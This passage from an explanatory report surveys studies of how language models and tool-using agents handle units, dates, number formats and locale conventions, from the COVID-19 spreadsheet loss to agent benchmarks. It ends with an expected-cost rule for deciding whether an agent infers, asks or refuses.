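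Their method also favours errors that people notice. A program that crashes gets fixed, and the programmer may write "fixed bug introduced by Copilot" in the record. A price that is wrong by a factor of 100 in a rarely used report may go unnoticed, and anyone who does find it may not know or mention that an AI wrote the line. So although the survey is good evidence about what annoys programmers, it is weak evidence that unit errors are rare. None of these studies gave the same tasks to human programmers, so they can't show whether AI makes more unit errors than people do.

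### The missing COVID-19 cases

In autumn 2020, England's health authorities learned of thousands of COVID-19 infections about a week late because of a file format. Laboratories sent their positive tests as text files, which can be any length. Public Health England loaded them into spreadsheets in the old XLS format, which holds at most 65,536 rows. Each case took up several rows, so the sheets filled up and the cases that didn't fit were lost.

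Between 25 September and 2 October, 15,841 cases went missing from the daily figures because of a format mismatch. The sender could supply a list of any length, but the recipient stored it in a file with a fixed limit. Unlike in the other errors, the values that remained were all correct. Those people got their test results as usual, but contact tracers, who were supposed to call them and warn anyone they might have infected, didn't receive their names until the error was found on 3 October.

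Fetzer and Graeber (2021), in *Measuring the scientific effectiveness of contact tracing*, realised that the loss of cases was close to an experiment, because nobody had chosen which cases to drop and some parts of England lost many more than others. If contact tracing works, infections should afterwards have risen faster in the areas that lost more cases than in areas that lost fewer but had been on a similar epidemic path.

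In simplified form, their method estimates one number, β:

later infections per head = what the area's earlier path predicts + β × late cases per head

Multiplying β by the number of late cases gives the national total, which Fetzer and Graeber estimated at more than 125,000 extra infections and more than 1,500 extra deaths.

That is about eight infections for every late case. A delay of a few days could lead to that many because infections multiply. If each infected person infects 1.2 others and the chain runs for eight rounds, one extra infection at the start grows to about 16 in all. The estimate therefore requires only one extra infection at the start for every two late cases, which is believable when nobody had warned those people's contacts.

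The evidence is stronger for the direction of the effect than for its size. The share of tests that came back positive also rose in the harder-hit areas, so the increase was not just a result of more testing. But late cases were more common in areas that already had many cases, and those areas might have got worse anyway. Fetzer and Graeber adjusted for earlier trends, which helps only if the trends would have continued. Travel probably spread some of the extra infections to the comparison areas, which would make the estimate too low.

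The published figures were also too low that week, which may have made some people less careful. If so, part of the increase came from their behaviour and not from late contact tracing. Those infections would still be a result of the spreadsheet error, but a comparison between areas would miss any effect that was the same across the whole country.

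## Controlled tests of language models on units, numbers and dates

Counting errors in finished code doesn't show whether the model misjudged which unit a number was in or knew the unit and converted it badly. Recognizing a convention and converting between units are separate abilities. Entering 03/04/2026 correctly from a British invoice requires recognizing the date convention, while turning 330 micrograms into milligrams requires only conversion.

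Researchers can tell the two apart by giving many models the same question and changing one thing at a time. Most of their experiments tested conversion. The models had no calculator, search or other tools.

### Comparing quantities in different units

Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked seven models which of two quantities was larger, such as 110 cm or 1.2 m, where one has the larger number and the other the larger unit. The models came from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families and ranged in size from 4 to 32 billion parameters. The questions covered lengths and masses, and some mixed metric and imperial units.

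The researchers measured how close each pair was with a margin:

margin = log(number₁) − log(number₂) + log(unit₁) − log(unit₂)

The logarithms are base 10, and each unit's size is in a common base unit such as metres. A positive margin means the first quantity is larger. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the margin is 2.04 − 0.08 − 2 − 0, or about −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly longer.

The models did well when the margin was large and much worse when it was near zero. Pairs that mixed metric and imperial units were harder than pairs within one system. Accuracy also changed with the wording of the question and with whether it used "m" or "meter".

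A model that converted both lengths to metres with small errors would also fail mostly on close pairs. Sasaki and colleagues therefore compared that explanation with a cruder one, in which the model separately weighs which number is larger and which unit is larger. They fitted simple formulas to predict how strongly a model preferred one answer. The table gives the share of the variation that three of these formulas explained for Qwen3-4B-Base on metric lengths. Close pairs are those in which one length is at most about 1.6 times the other.

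| What the formula uses | All pairs | Close pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The margin | 69% | 2% |
| Both lengths in a common unit | 69% | 4% |
| Which number is larger and which unit is larger | 82% | 76% |

The formula in the last row ignores how much larger the number or the unit is, yet it predicts the model's preferences best. Metric units of length differ by a factor of at least ten, so when two close lengths are in different units, the larger number always belongs to the smaller unit. The two clues, number and unit, then favor opposite answers, and the result depends on which the model weighs more heavily. Sasaki and colleagues also altered the model's internal state directly. Changing the parts that tracked the two clues shifted the answers more effectively than changing the parts that matched the other explanations.

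These shortcuts matter less for the largest convention errors. A dose 1,000 times over its limit has a margin of 3, well above the range where the models struggled, while mistaking pounds for kilograms gives a margin of only 0.34. The prompts asked the models to name the larger quantity without working it out first, so the results don't show how well the models compare quantities after writing out a conversion.

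### One quantity in several notations

A word problem should have the same answer whether it mentions 3/4 of a litre or 0.75 litres. *Same Quantity, Different Answer* (Atta-Duncan, 2026) tested this on language models with 3,600 problems. Each problem had a standard version and at least one other with a quantity written as a fraction, percentage or word, or in scientific notation or a smaller unit. When a problem gave 200 cm instead of 2 m, it still asked for the answer in metres.

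Atta-Duncan tested five systems that anyone can download: the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, two compressed copies of the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, GPT-OSS-20B and Mistral Small 4. They solved between 96.9 and 99.6 percent of the standard versions. The share of problems that a system solved in every version was lower, from 84.8 percent for Mistral Small 4 to 98.1 percent for GPT-OSS-20B.

Changing the unit had little effect on most of the models. On the 1,000 problems that tested this, the Qwen models' accuracy did not drop, and GPT-OSS-20B's fell from 99.7 to 97.1 percent. Accuracy for Mistral Small 4, the largest of the five, fell from 98.0 to 69.9 percent, and 265 of its wrong answers were off by an exact power of ten. The scoring program accepted any common unit and converted it, so 450 cm would have counted as 4.5 m. Those 265 answers therefore had numbers that didn't match their units,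 as if the model had added 200 cm and 250 cm and answered "450 m".

This may be specific to one model. Its unit errors were concentrated in two of the four types of unit problem, and Atta-Duncan had switched off its reasoning mode, which works through a problem before answering. The Qwen models handled units well without reasoning, but lost 6 to 8 percentage points when a decimal became a fraction.

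The scoring also had a convention mismatch. The prompt asked for a number and a unit on the last line but didn't specify how to write the number. The program accepted 8230 and 8.23e3 but rejected 8.23 × 10³, so it marked many correct answers wrong. These initial scores could have made all five systems look bad at scientific notation. Atta-Duncan then converted answers in the rejected format to an accepted one and rescored them, and the figures above are the corrected ones.

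When a system got a problem wrong, it almost never gave the same wrong answer to every version. One possible check, then, is to ask a question in several notations and distrust the answer if it changes. Atta-Duncan tried this on 120 problems and compared it with rewording the question. Changing the notation was no better than rewording at identifying wrong answers and raised many more false alarms, probably because the systems solved nearly all the standard versions, so changing the notation often introduced new errors.

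### A correct conversion into an unexpected unit

A model may also have to continue work that another program started. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models the opening steps of solutions to school maths problems and asked them to finish. In one version, they changed the unit partway through. One problem asks how many hours Larry jogs in two weeks. The original solution reaches 240 minutes, while the altered one reaches 14,400 seconds. Both are correct, so the model only has to notice the unit and convert to hours.

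Each model attempted 100 such problems. The table shows how often five of the models reached the right answer, and the average for all 13.

| Model | After the original steps | After the changed unit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 98% |
| Mistral Large | 97% | 96% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 91% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 97% | 77% |
| Ministral 3B | 83% | 50% |
| Average of all 13 | 95% | 86% |

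The researchers marked only the drops for GPT-4o-mini and Ministral 3B as statistically significant, so the smaller drop for GPT-5.2 could be partly due to chance. In another version they inserted a false sum, such as 9 × 4 = 15, which lowered the models' scores by 18 points on average. Small models' scores fell much more with the false sum than with the changed unit. GPT-5.2's score fell by about the same amount with each, 7 points and 8.

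In one problem, Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected that the solution gave 10,800 seconds instead of 180 minutes, and recalculated. GPT-4o-mini continued in seconds and answered 9,600 seconds, although the question required minutes.

Aravindan and Kejriwal warn that many of the problems never name a unit for the answer. If a question asks only "How long will it take?", a correct answer in seconds may not match an answer key in minutes. Some of the drop therefore comes from models that made no conversion error but answered in the new unit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also wrote the altered steps, which may have made them easier for that model to handle.

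The planted steps in the published examples include their unit. A number without a unit, such as 14,400, would be a harder test and closer to the thruster file that misled the navigators of Mars Climate Orbiter.

### How tokens break up a date

Language models process text in chunks called tokens. The tokeniser, the program that makes these chunks, follows common patterns in text rather than the structure of a date. Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao (2025) report in *Date Fragments* that the tokenisers of Llama 3 and GPT-4o split 10271606 (27 October 1606) into 102, 716 and 06. The chunk 102 contains the month and the first digit of the day, and 716 contains the second digit of the day and the start of the year. To add ten days to this date, a model first has to identify which digits form the month, day and year.

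The researchers scored how badly a tokeniser breaks up a date by adding four penalties:

- 0.10 if it splits the year, month or day
- 0.10 if it loses the separators
- 0.05 for each token beyond the number a clean split would need
- up to 0.30 for how far its set of tokens differs from that of a clean split

They then compared these scores with accuracy on questions about dates, using models of up to 14 billion parameters and GPT-4o-mini. Accuracy was lower where dates were more broken up, with a correlation of −0.61 across models and historical periods and −0.42 across models and date formats. GPT-4o-mini got 70.5 percent right for dates between 2010 and 2025 but 58.2 percent for later dates, which its tokeniser breaks up more.

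Neither correlation shows that the tokens caused the errors. Dates after 2025 are rarer in training text, so a model might handle them badly however the tokeniser split them. Models also did worse on dates without separators, such as 03122025, but people find those harder to read too.

*What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bhatia, Isa and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, narrows the claim. It tests 750 questions, each in five languages and four date formats, for 15,000 in all. Some versions use the Islamic or Chinese lunar calendar. In date arithmetic, the correlation between broken-up dates and accuracy across models was −0.97 in Hausa and −0.89 in Arabic, but only −0.17 in English, and it was also weak in German and Chinese.

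In English and Chinese, accuracy depended more on how neatly a model arranged years internally than on how dates were split into tokens. The researchers measured this neatness by testing how well a straight-line formula could recover the year from the model's internal state. Its correlation with accuracy was 0.77 in English, 0.75 in Chinese and 0.10 in Hausa. The researchers suspect that models see enough split dates in English to learn to reassemble them. Token splitting is therefore a weak explanation for an agent's date errors in English. It may be a good one in languages with less training text, but the evidence for those languages comes only from Arabic and Hausa.

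The accuracy figures in this follow-up do not reliably measure what the models can do. GPT-4o scored 54 percent in English and 71 percent in Arabic. The 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 averaged 17 percent, while the 4-billion-parameter version averaged 42 percent. The models had to answer without examples or step-by-step instructions, so part of the difference may come from how each model responds to such prompts.

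### Stronger models and clearly written dates

*PRIMETIME* (Gaere and von Wangenheim, 2025) tested stronger models on three tasks with dates written in untidy but unambiguous ways. The first task was to rewrite a date such as "Mar.31.2026, 19:34:23 Tue" in the international standard form. The second was to add 250 days to a date already in that form, and the third was to say whether someone who needs 250 days to prepare will be ready for an event. Random guessing would score 50 percent on the third task.

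The researchers worded each task in eight or nine ways and asked 100 questions with each wording. The table gives each model's lowest and highest scores across those wordings, in percent.

| Model | Rewrite a date | Add 250 days | Plan for an event |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 89–98 | 88–97 | 60–86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–90 | 71–100 | 98–100 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 70–92 | 67–85 | 50–99 |
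| Gemini 3 Flash | Not reported | 24–100 | 99–100 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Not reported | Not reported | 54–100 |

The prompt's wording mattered so much because it often determined whether the model worked through the problem. Claude Opus 4.5 scored between 54 and 68 percent on the event question when the prompt didn't ask for reasoning, and 100 percent on all three prompts that did. Gaere and von Wangenheim observed that Anthropic's models wrote out their working only on request. An agent that writes a date straight into a tool call may therefore skip the working that would have made the date right.

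Asking for reasoning didn't always help. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 100 percent on adding 250 days to a date with a prompt for the answer alone, and 71 percent with a prompt that added examples and a request for reasoning. Models' wrong answers on this task were usually off by more than 100 days.

Even a small model can learn these conversions. After training on 50,000 examples, a half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 scored 100 percent on both rewriting dates and adding 250 days to them. The test questions came from the same generator as the training examples, so the model might do worse on dates written by people.

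None of these experiments on units and dates included the leading models of late 2026. The strongest models tested date from 2025, and several already converted almost perfectly with a suitable prompt. The failures of a 4-billion-parameter model therefore don't show how today's best systems perform, though they remain relevant to anyone who runs a small model to save money. Better calculation also doesn't resolve whether 03/04/2026 is in March or April. Gaere and von Wangenheim avoided that problem by writing the month as a word and using US settings throughout, so that every question had a single right answer.

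### Grading that accepts either reading

*Date Fragments* contains ambiguous dates. One question is what date falls 10,000 days before 5/4/2025. The answer is 18 November 1997 if 5/4 means 5 April, and 17 December 1997 if it means 4 May. The answer key lists both, and a model gets full marks for either.

The 2026 follow-up uses the same rule. GPT-4o graded the answers and was told that the key "lists every valid interpretation; accept any". The researchers wanted to test arithmetic, and this rule keeps a model that calculated correctly from being marked wrong for its choice of reading. But it also means the test cannot show whether a model noticed that there were two readings.

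Suppose that four models answer the question about 5/4/2025, and that all of them can subtract days perfectly.

| What the model does | Grade |
| --- | --- |
| Always assumes the US order | Correct |
| Always assumes the British order | Correct |
| Picks an order at random | Correct |
| Asks which order the user means | Probably "not attempted" |

Only the last model, which replied with a question, has shown that it recognised the ambiguity, and it would get the lowest score. Bhatia and colleagues told the grader to mark refusals, guesses and irrelevant answers as "not attempted", and a question would fall into this category because it gives none of the dates in the answer key. In the 2025 study, they counted only correct answers towards overall accuracy, so asking would have lowered a model's score as much as getting the sum wrong.

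A model could also get full marks while being inconsistent. If it read 5/4/2025 as April in one answer and as May in the next, both answers would be correct under this rule, although at least one would be wrong in a real calendar.

### Numbers and dates in translation

Translation comes closer to testing recognition, because the language of a sentence is a clue to its conventions. In a German text, 123.456 probably means more than a hundred thousand, so a model translating it into English should write 123,456. *Analysis of Numerical Localisation in LLM Translations* (Kaye, 2026) tested this between English and German with numbers, dates and times, using sentences from European Parliament debates, medicines documents and news commentary.

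Kaye tested five models small enough to run on an ordinary gaming computer, including three specialised translation models. Each translated value could earn one point for being right and another for having the right format. The best model, the general-purpose Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, averaged 79 percent when the prompt simply asked for a translation. On numbers, it scored 92 percent from English into German and 88 percent from German into English. Because the scores combine value and format, they don't show how many numbers ended up wrong by a factor of 1,000.

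The five models averaged 50.3 percent when simply asked to translate. Adding each language's rules to the prompt, such as which mark separates decimals, raised the average to 53.3 percent. Asking the models to explain their steps lowered the average to 40.2 percent. Kaye calls the gain from adding the rules statistically significant, but its p-value of 0.0106 was above the study's own threshold of 0.0083. The gain met that threshold only when the prompt also named the locale, as in "English (en_GB)".

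Naming the locale made little difference by itself. The plain request scored 49.8 percent with the locale and 50.3 percent without it. Kaye had expected it to help, and the scoring may explain part of the result. The program that checked dates accepted both the British and the US order, so a model that followed the instruction and put the day first scored no higher for doing so. The rules in the prompt also didn't specify whether the day or the month comes first, only that numerical dates use slashes in English and full stops in German.

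Many of the mistakes were unrelated to recognising a convention. Models turned "14 Uhr" (2 pm) into 2:30 pm, left out the day of a date, or wrote a date entirely in words. The two weakest models sometimes repeated an example from the prompt instead of responding to the sentence.

### US conventions in benchmark texts

A model that always assumed US conventions would do badly in a British office but might do well on standard tests. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?*, searched the questions and answers of 11 widely used language model benchmarks and counted US spellings, date orders, time formats and units, along with the alternatives to each. US forms made up 62 to 94 percent of the matches.

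Much of that was spelling, which rarely changes the meaning of a value. Excluding spelling, US forms were still the majority in eight of the 11 benchmarks, but their share ranged from 22.5 percent in a set of school science questions to 90.5 percent in a test of truthfulness. It was 83 percent in GSM8K, the collection of maths problems that Aravindan and Kejriwal used for their test of changed units.

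These shares probably overstate how American the benchmarks are, because the count treats "7:00 pm" and distances in miles as US forms, although both are common in Britain. The audit suggests that many of these tests would seldom penalise a model for preferring US readings. It doesn't show that models have this preference, because it examined only the benchmarks' text.

Scoring rules can also penalise correct answers for their spelling or date format. Nayeem and Rafiei took correct answers from DROP, a reading comprehension benchmark, and rewrote them with a different spelling or date order, for example changing "April 21, 2025" to "21 April 2025". DROP's exact-match score fell from 100 to 33 percent. The comparison used only 12 pairs of answers, so the size of the fall is uncertain. DROP's other score, which gives credit for shared words, did not penalise the rewritten dates.

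The researchers also read the documentation of the 11 benchmarks and of five collections of captioned images. Four of the 16 mentioned which spellings, date formats, units or other local conventions they used, and only one recorded this in a form that others could check.

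## Controlled tests of tool-using agents

A single wrong price or date can affect every later step of an agent's work. Some researchers have tested this by planting a wrong value partway through a task. Others have set up tasks in which the user's language differs from the tools', so the agent has to work out which language each tool accepts.

### A wrong value in the middle of a workflow

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RITE*, tested ten language models on nine e-commerce workflows in commercial use, such as recommending products or coaching the host of a live sales stream. They replayed a recorded run up to a chosen point, changed one value there, and let the model carry on with the same tools. Each of the 167 test cases had three versions:

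1. The recorded value, which was correct.
2. A visible failure, such as an error message or an empty field.
3. A silent error, in the form of a plausible wrong value.

The models could recover from either kind of failure by calling the same tool again, which then returned the correct value. The table shows how many tasks the models completed and how often they noticed a silent error. A model counted as noticing an error only if it identified a problem and acted on it, for example by checking with another tool.

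| Model | Completed with correct value | Completed after visible failure | Completed after silent error | Silent errors noticed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.5% | 50.7% | 40.3% | 33.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 52.6% | 36.3% | 28.0% |
| Range for all ten models | 71.6–82.7% | 50.7–56.4% | 27.7–40.3% | 20.8–33.6% |

Silent errors roughly halved the completion rate. Visible failures also lowered it, so only part of the drop came from the error being hidden. On the same cases, the models' completion rate was about 21 percentage points higher when the failure was visible.

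The true completion rates are probably higher than these, because the language model that graded the answers was stricter than human reviewers. When six people checked 100 runs, a majority judged 89 successful, while the model passed 69. The differences between the three versions are more reliable, because the same model graded them all.

In one case, researchers changed the category of one article in a user's reading history from stocks to cats. GLM-5.2 then had to decide whether the user, who followed news about the battery maker CATL and ways to earn money with AI, was more interested in finance or pets. The model looked through summaries of the user's videos, found nothing about finance, took this as evidence of an interest in pets, and recommended cat litter. The request itself mentioned the CATL news, so there was evidence of the mistake outside the incorrect field, as there was with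 the 65 children on the Birmingham flight's load sheet.

Models that noticed an error often still failed to reach a correct answer. Those that called the original tool again completed 65.5 percent of tasks, compared with 38.7 percent for those that didn't. Models called it again in only 147 of about 1,575 runs with a silent error. Some recovered the correct value and later lost it. Qwen3.6-35B, for example, fetched the right start and end times for a live stream but later replaced them with a ten-minute window of its own. It had called the tool again only because the request also lacked an identifier, which caused a visible error.

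### Which planted errors resemble convention mismatches

The results varied widely with the kind of value that Zhang and colleagues changed. These figures cover all ten models.

| Change | Cases | Noticed | Tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A category to a broader or narrower one | 17 | 9.9% | 14.0% |
| A category to a neighbouring one | 20 | 12.1% | 19.9% |
| A number to one in a nearby range | 32 | 34.2% | 22.4% |
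| A phrase to a similar one with a different meaning | 40 | 23.1% | 30.7% |
| An attribute, such as a user's interests | 35 | 26.8% | 47.9% |
| A person or item to a similar one | 23 | 25.8% | 50.7% |

Models detected the category errors least often. These errors resemble mismatches in a default category, such as "Miss" for an adult passenger. The researchers suggest that a wrong category looks odd only in context, since an interest in cats is surprising only if you know what else the user reads.

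The number errors resemble unit errors that change a value by a small factor, such as pounds taken for kilograms. Models detected about a third of them, a higher share than for any other kind of error. Some would have done no harm in practice. For example, average watch times of 64 and 77 seconds both exceed a 60-second threshold, so the shop would do the same thing with either number. The test left out impossible and plainly out-of-range numbers, which would exclude many errors of a factor of 100 or more. Agents might detect a $4,200 refund on a $42 order more often than these smaller errors.

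Recovery was probably easier in this test than it would be after a convention mismatch. A tool that reports prices in cents will return 4200 every time an agent calls it, because the tool is working properly, so retrying doesn't reveal the mismatch. Repeating the fuel check on the Air Canada flight likewise failed to reveal the unit error.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a remedy called State Checker, which tells the model to consider whether each tool result is trustworthy or needs checking before using it. They gave it to three models on about half the cases. The models noticed more errors and repeated more calls, but their completion rates rose only modestly, and Claude Opus 4.8's did not rise at all. Suspicion would help even less with a convention mismatch if the agent responded by calling the same tool again. The agent would need the tool's documentation or an independent figure,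 such as the amount of the original payment.

### Faulty documentation and missing values

An agent can also introduce a wrong value when it fills in a tool call. Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains*, studied this with four models released between 2022 and 2024. They started with 600 correct runs for each model, made one of 15 changes to the tool's documentation, the user's request or the results of earlier tools, and checked whether the model still filled in the same values. For six of the changes, the table gives the share of runs in which a value departed from what the task required.

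| Change | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o mini | ToolLLaMA-v2 | Qwen2.5-Plus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Field names in results respelled, as in "startTime" | 19.0% | 20.2% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Field names in results replaced by "Object_1" and so on | 18.3% | 19.3% | 3.7% | 9.3% |
| Descriptions of two arguments swapped | 21.5% | 19.0% | 6.5% | 8.2% |
| Descriptions taken from unrelated tools | 27.8% | 26.0% | 18.7% | 11.7% |
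| Wrong data types in the documentation | 46.0% | 49.0% | 37.8% | 14.2% |
| First value removed from the request | 58.2% | 51.3% | 55.2% | 41.7% |

The first row is a baseline, because respelling a field name should make no difference. The two GPT models still departed from the task in about a fifth of these runs, so ordinary variation between runs probably explains much of their failure rate under the other changes.

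Removing a value from the request hurt performance most. The models often made up a replacement and called the tool anyway. An agent that assumes a currency the customer never named makes a similar error, although in that case only the unit is missing, not the value.

Replacing the field names with "Object_1" had little effect, but few runs depended on those names because most of the values that the models needed were in the user's request. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether labels such as "price_cents" matter. Swapping two descriptions also made little difference to three of the models. They apparently relied on the arguments' names or on the request, which is a concern when only the description gives the unit.

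The study's published examples include a call that failed because the model entered "Australia" where the tool required an abbreviation. In another example, the user asked about Australia but the model entered "US", which raised no error because it is a valid region. None of the 15 changes affected a unit, a currency or the order of a date.

### Which language the tool accepts

If a customer writes in Spanish to add "pan sin gluten" to an order and the agent sends the shop's program "gluten-free bread", the translation is correct, but a program that searches a Spanish catalogue may not find the item. Chauhan, Butler and colleagues call this argument language mismatch in *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (2026). They translated an English set of tool-calling tasks into other languages, with the rule that a value taken from the user stays in the user's language unless the tool's specification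 requires another.

On the Spanish tasks, the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 chose the right tool and argument names 91.5 percent of the time, put every text value in the right language 52.3 percent of the time, and got the whole call right 32.3 percent of the time. The researchers kept only tasks that had a translated value or on which an untrained model had already used the wrong language, so these error rates are higher than a typical user would see.

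The untrained model used the right language 92.3 percent of the time when a tool offered a fixed list of values, compared with 48.5 percent for free text. Telling the model to preserve the user's language raised the share of calls with all values in the right language from 52.3 to 59.9 percent, but the model still tended to revert to English when the tool's documentation was in English. Training on Spanish examples raised the same share to 79.1 percent and the share of fully correct calls to 67.4 percent.

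Chauhan and colleagues estimate that language mismatch caused 30 percent of the untrained model's failed calls, and 47 percent after a form of reinforcement learning. But their formula counts the calls that had the right language and failed for some other reason. The calls that failed at the language step are those with the right arguments but the wrong language:

(91.5 − 52.3) ÷ (100 − 32.3) = 58 percent

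The same calculation gives 36 percent for the model after reinforcement learning. Language mismatch therefore made up a larger share of the original problem than the paper reports, and training reduced that share.

Keeping the user's language can also be the wrong choice. In tau-bench, a widely used English benchmark, a language model plays a customer, and an agent handles the customer's airline, shopping or mobile phone problem. For *SEATauBench*, Nguyen, Adila and colleagues (2026) built software to translate tau-bench into Mandarin, Vietnamese, Thai, Indonesian and Filipino. For *J-tau*, Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) used that software to make a Japanese version and compared it with one they had adapted and reviewed more carefully.

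In the machine-translated version, the tool descriptions were in Japanese, but some of the programs behind them accepted only English. One customer wanted to cancel an order that was "no longer needed". The agent sent that reason in Japanese, exactly as the description listed it, and got an error. It tried the same words again, then passed the customer to a human. The translation software is meant to convert such values back into English before the tool runs, but evidently it didn't.

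This kind of fault was common in the shopping tasks. Yano and colleagues had another model classify the cause of every failure. In GLM-5.2's 342 attempts at the machine-translated tasks, the classifier attributed 54 failures to the test itself, compared with 4 in the careful version. An agent that Chauhan and colleagues had trained to keep the user's language would make this error every time, even though its behavior would be correct according to the tool's description.

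Names caused similar problems. One customer gave the name Daiki Johnson in Japanese script, and the search failed because the database stored it in Latin letters. The agent asked about the spelling, tried again and found the account. In the carefully adapted version, a small model asked a customer for her given name followed by her family name, but she answered "Sasaki Haruka", with the family name first, as is usual in Japan. The model treated Sasaki as the given name and found no match.

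All these errors were visible because the tool rejected the value or found no match. A calendar that receives 07/08/2026 with the day and month in the wrong order books the wrong date without reporting an error.

### Translating one layer at a time

Nguyen and colleagues translated different parts of the task separately to find out which caused the most difficulty. They tested GPT-5 mini, Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2.5.

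| Translated from English | Average success |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 62% |
| Conversation only | 61% |
| Tool descriptions only | 55% |
| Conversation, tool descriptions, company rules and data | 51% |

The figure for tool descriptions covers only two of the three models, so part of that drop may come from leaving out the third model. When everything was translated, success rates ranged from 45 percent in Thai to 58 percent in Mandarin.

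Wrong values in tool calls explain little of the decline. With everything translated, agents made about 0.9 argument errors per 100 turns, while they omitted a required action more than six times and broke the company's rules about as often. Argument errors are rare partly because the software translates the agent's values back into standard English before the tool uses them, which removes most differences of convention.

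Some of the remaining loss may come from the translations. An audit of the shopping data found that 2,849 of 14,890 ordered items had different product names in the customer's order and the catalogue. Nguyen and colleagues corrected the names for a later release, but the published scores come from the uncorrected files. Shopping was the hardest area for all three models once everything was translated. Qwen3-235B's success rate there fell from 59 to 25 percent, but nobody has measured how much of the drop the mismatched names caused.

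Yano and colleagues tested a mixture that many companies use, with customers speaking Japanese and tools defined in English, and compared it with a fully Japanese version on the mobile phone tasks. GLM-5.2 scored 97.7 percent with English tools and 98.2 percent with Japanese ones, and the largest Qwen3.5 model scored slightly higher with English tools. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 fell from 50 to 31 percent, though its results varied widely between trials. Capable models can evidently translate between a user and a tool when both conventions are clear. The customer and the tools used the same currency and time zone, so this test didn't require converting amounts or times.

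Changing the language can also lower a score for reasons unrelated to conventions. Kimi K3 scored 88.9 percent on the mobile phone tasks in English and 67.0 percent in Japanese. Most of the gap came from an instruction in the prompt to write valid JSON, the format used for tool calls. In Japanese, the model also applied this instruction to its replies to customers. Removing the instruction raised its Japanese score to 84.8 percent.

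The original tau-bench scoring also excluded visible failures in which a model repeatedly returned nothing or a malformed tool call. Under that scoring, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 scored 93.3 percent on the English airline tasks. It scored 28.7 percent when Yano and colleagues counted the excluded attempts as failures.

### The same tasks in ten more languages

In *OMNILINGUALGAIA2*, Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026) tested seven agents on a simulated phone with apps such as email and a calendar. They translated the tasks and the apps' contents into ten languages and counted a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. Average scores in those languages were 8.8 to 18.4 percentage points lower than in English, depending on the agent.

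Wrong numbers didn't account for the difference in results between English and the other languages. For the three agents examined in detail, failures on numerical checks changed by less than half a percentage point. The agents mostly failed by taking too many or too few actions, or by writing a poor reply. However, timestamps and identifiers stayed the same in every language, so the test didn't introduce new date formats that the agents could misread.

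A mistranslated word can lead an agent to run a valid search for the wrong thing. One task asked in English for calendar events "whose titles begin with 'Research'", but the Spanish, Chinese and Japanese versions used a word for job titles. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in all three attempts in English and Indonesian, and failed every attempt in the other three languages.

Caciolai and colleagues attribute 55 percent of the gap between English and the other languages to mistakes by the agent, 35 percent to translation defects like this one, and 10 percent to grading errors. This breakdown covers only Claude Opus 4.7. A language model made the initial judgements, and human reviewers agreed with 128 of the 140 they checked.

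*BabelArena* (2026) covers 23 languages and also builds on tau-bench. According to Yano and colleagues, it doesn't adapt names, addresses and other local details. It therefore doesn't test whether an agent can handle a customer and a tool that use different local conventions.

### How the tests treated dates, money and units

None of the six tests in the table changed a unit, date order or currency scale on only one side of a tool call.

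| Test | What varied | Treatment of dates, money and units |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zhang and colleagues | One value in a workflow | Some numbers and times changed, but not their units or formats |
| Xiong and colleagues | Documentation, requests and results | No change of unit, currency or date order |
| Chauhan and colleagues | Language of text values | Formats required by the tool stayed fixed |
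| Nguyen and colleagues | Language of conversation, tools and data | Numbers and dates stayed fixed, and currencies stayed American |
| Yano and colleagues | Language, names, places, currency and time zone | Yen and Japanese time replaced dollars and US Eastern time for customer and tools alike |
| Caciolai and colleagues | Language of tasks and app contents | Timestamps stayed fixed |

Fixing these values makes scoring easier because a program can compare the final state of a database with one correct answer, whatever language the customer spoke. Because the values are fixed, however, the drops in these scores can't be used to estimate how often agents confuse units or dates.

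Yano and colleagues came closest to varying a currency. They converted every price from dollars to yen at 150 yen to the dollar and rounded it to a whole yen. They changed the database, the tools and the customer's instructions together, so an agent could copy a price of 22,984 from one tool to another without knowing that it was in yen.

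## A decision rule for inferring, asking or refusing

An agent that never makes a conversion error still has to decide what to do when nobody has stated the convention. Suppose it has to pay an invoice due on 03/04/2026. It can infer (act on the most likely reading), ask someone, or refuse (decline to act and say why). The right choice depends on how sure the agent is and how much harm a mistake would do.

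### The expected cost of each choice

Five quantities matter:

- p is the probability that the likeliest reading is right.
- L is the loss if the agent acts on a wrong reading.
- c is the cost of a question, including the interruption and the delay.
- q is the probability that the answer is right.
- h is the cost of not acting.

An agent that infers is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected loss is (1 − p)L. If it asks, it loses c every time, and it also loses L when the answer is wrong, which happens with probability 1 − q. Its expected loss is then c + (1 − q)L. If it refuses, it loses h whatever the date meant. The best choice is the one with the lowest expected loss.

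Asking beats inferring when

c + (1 − q)L < (1 − p)L

Subtracting (1 − q)L from both sides leaves

c < (q − p)L

The right-hand side is the average loss that asking prevents, because asking changes the chance of being right from p to q. When q is no higher than p, asking prevents no loss on average, and the agent shouldn't ask even if c is zero. The same condition gives a confidence threshold of q − c/L, and an agent that can ask should infer only when p is above it.

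L has to include losses to people who have no say in whether the agent asks, such as a supplier or a patient. An agent that counted only its own user's losses would ask too rarely.

### Three cases with numbers

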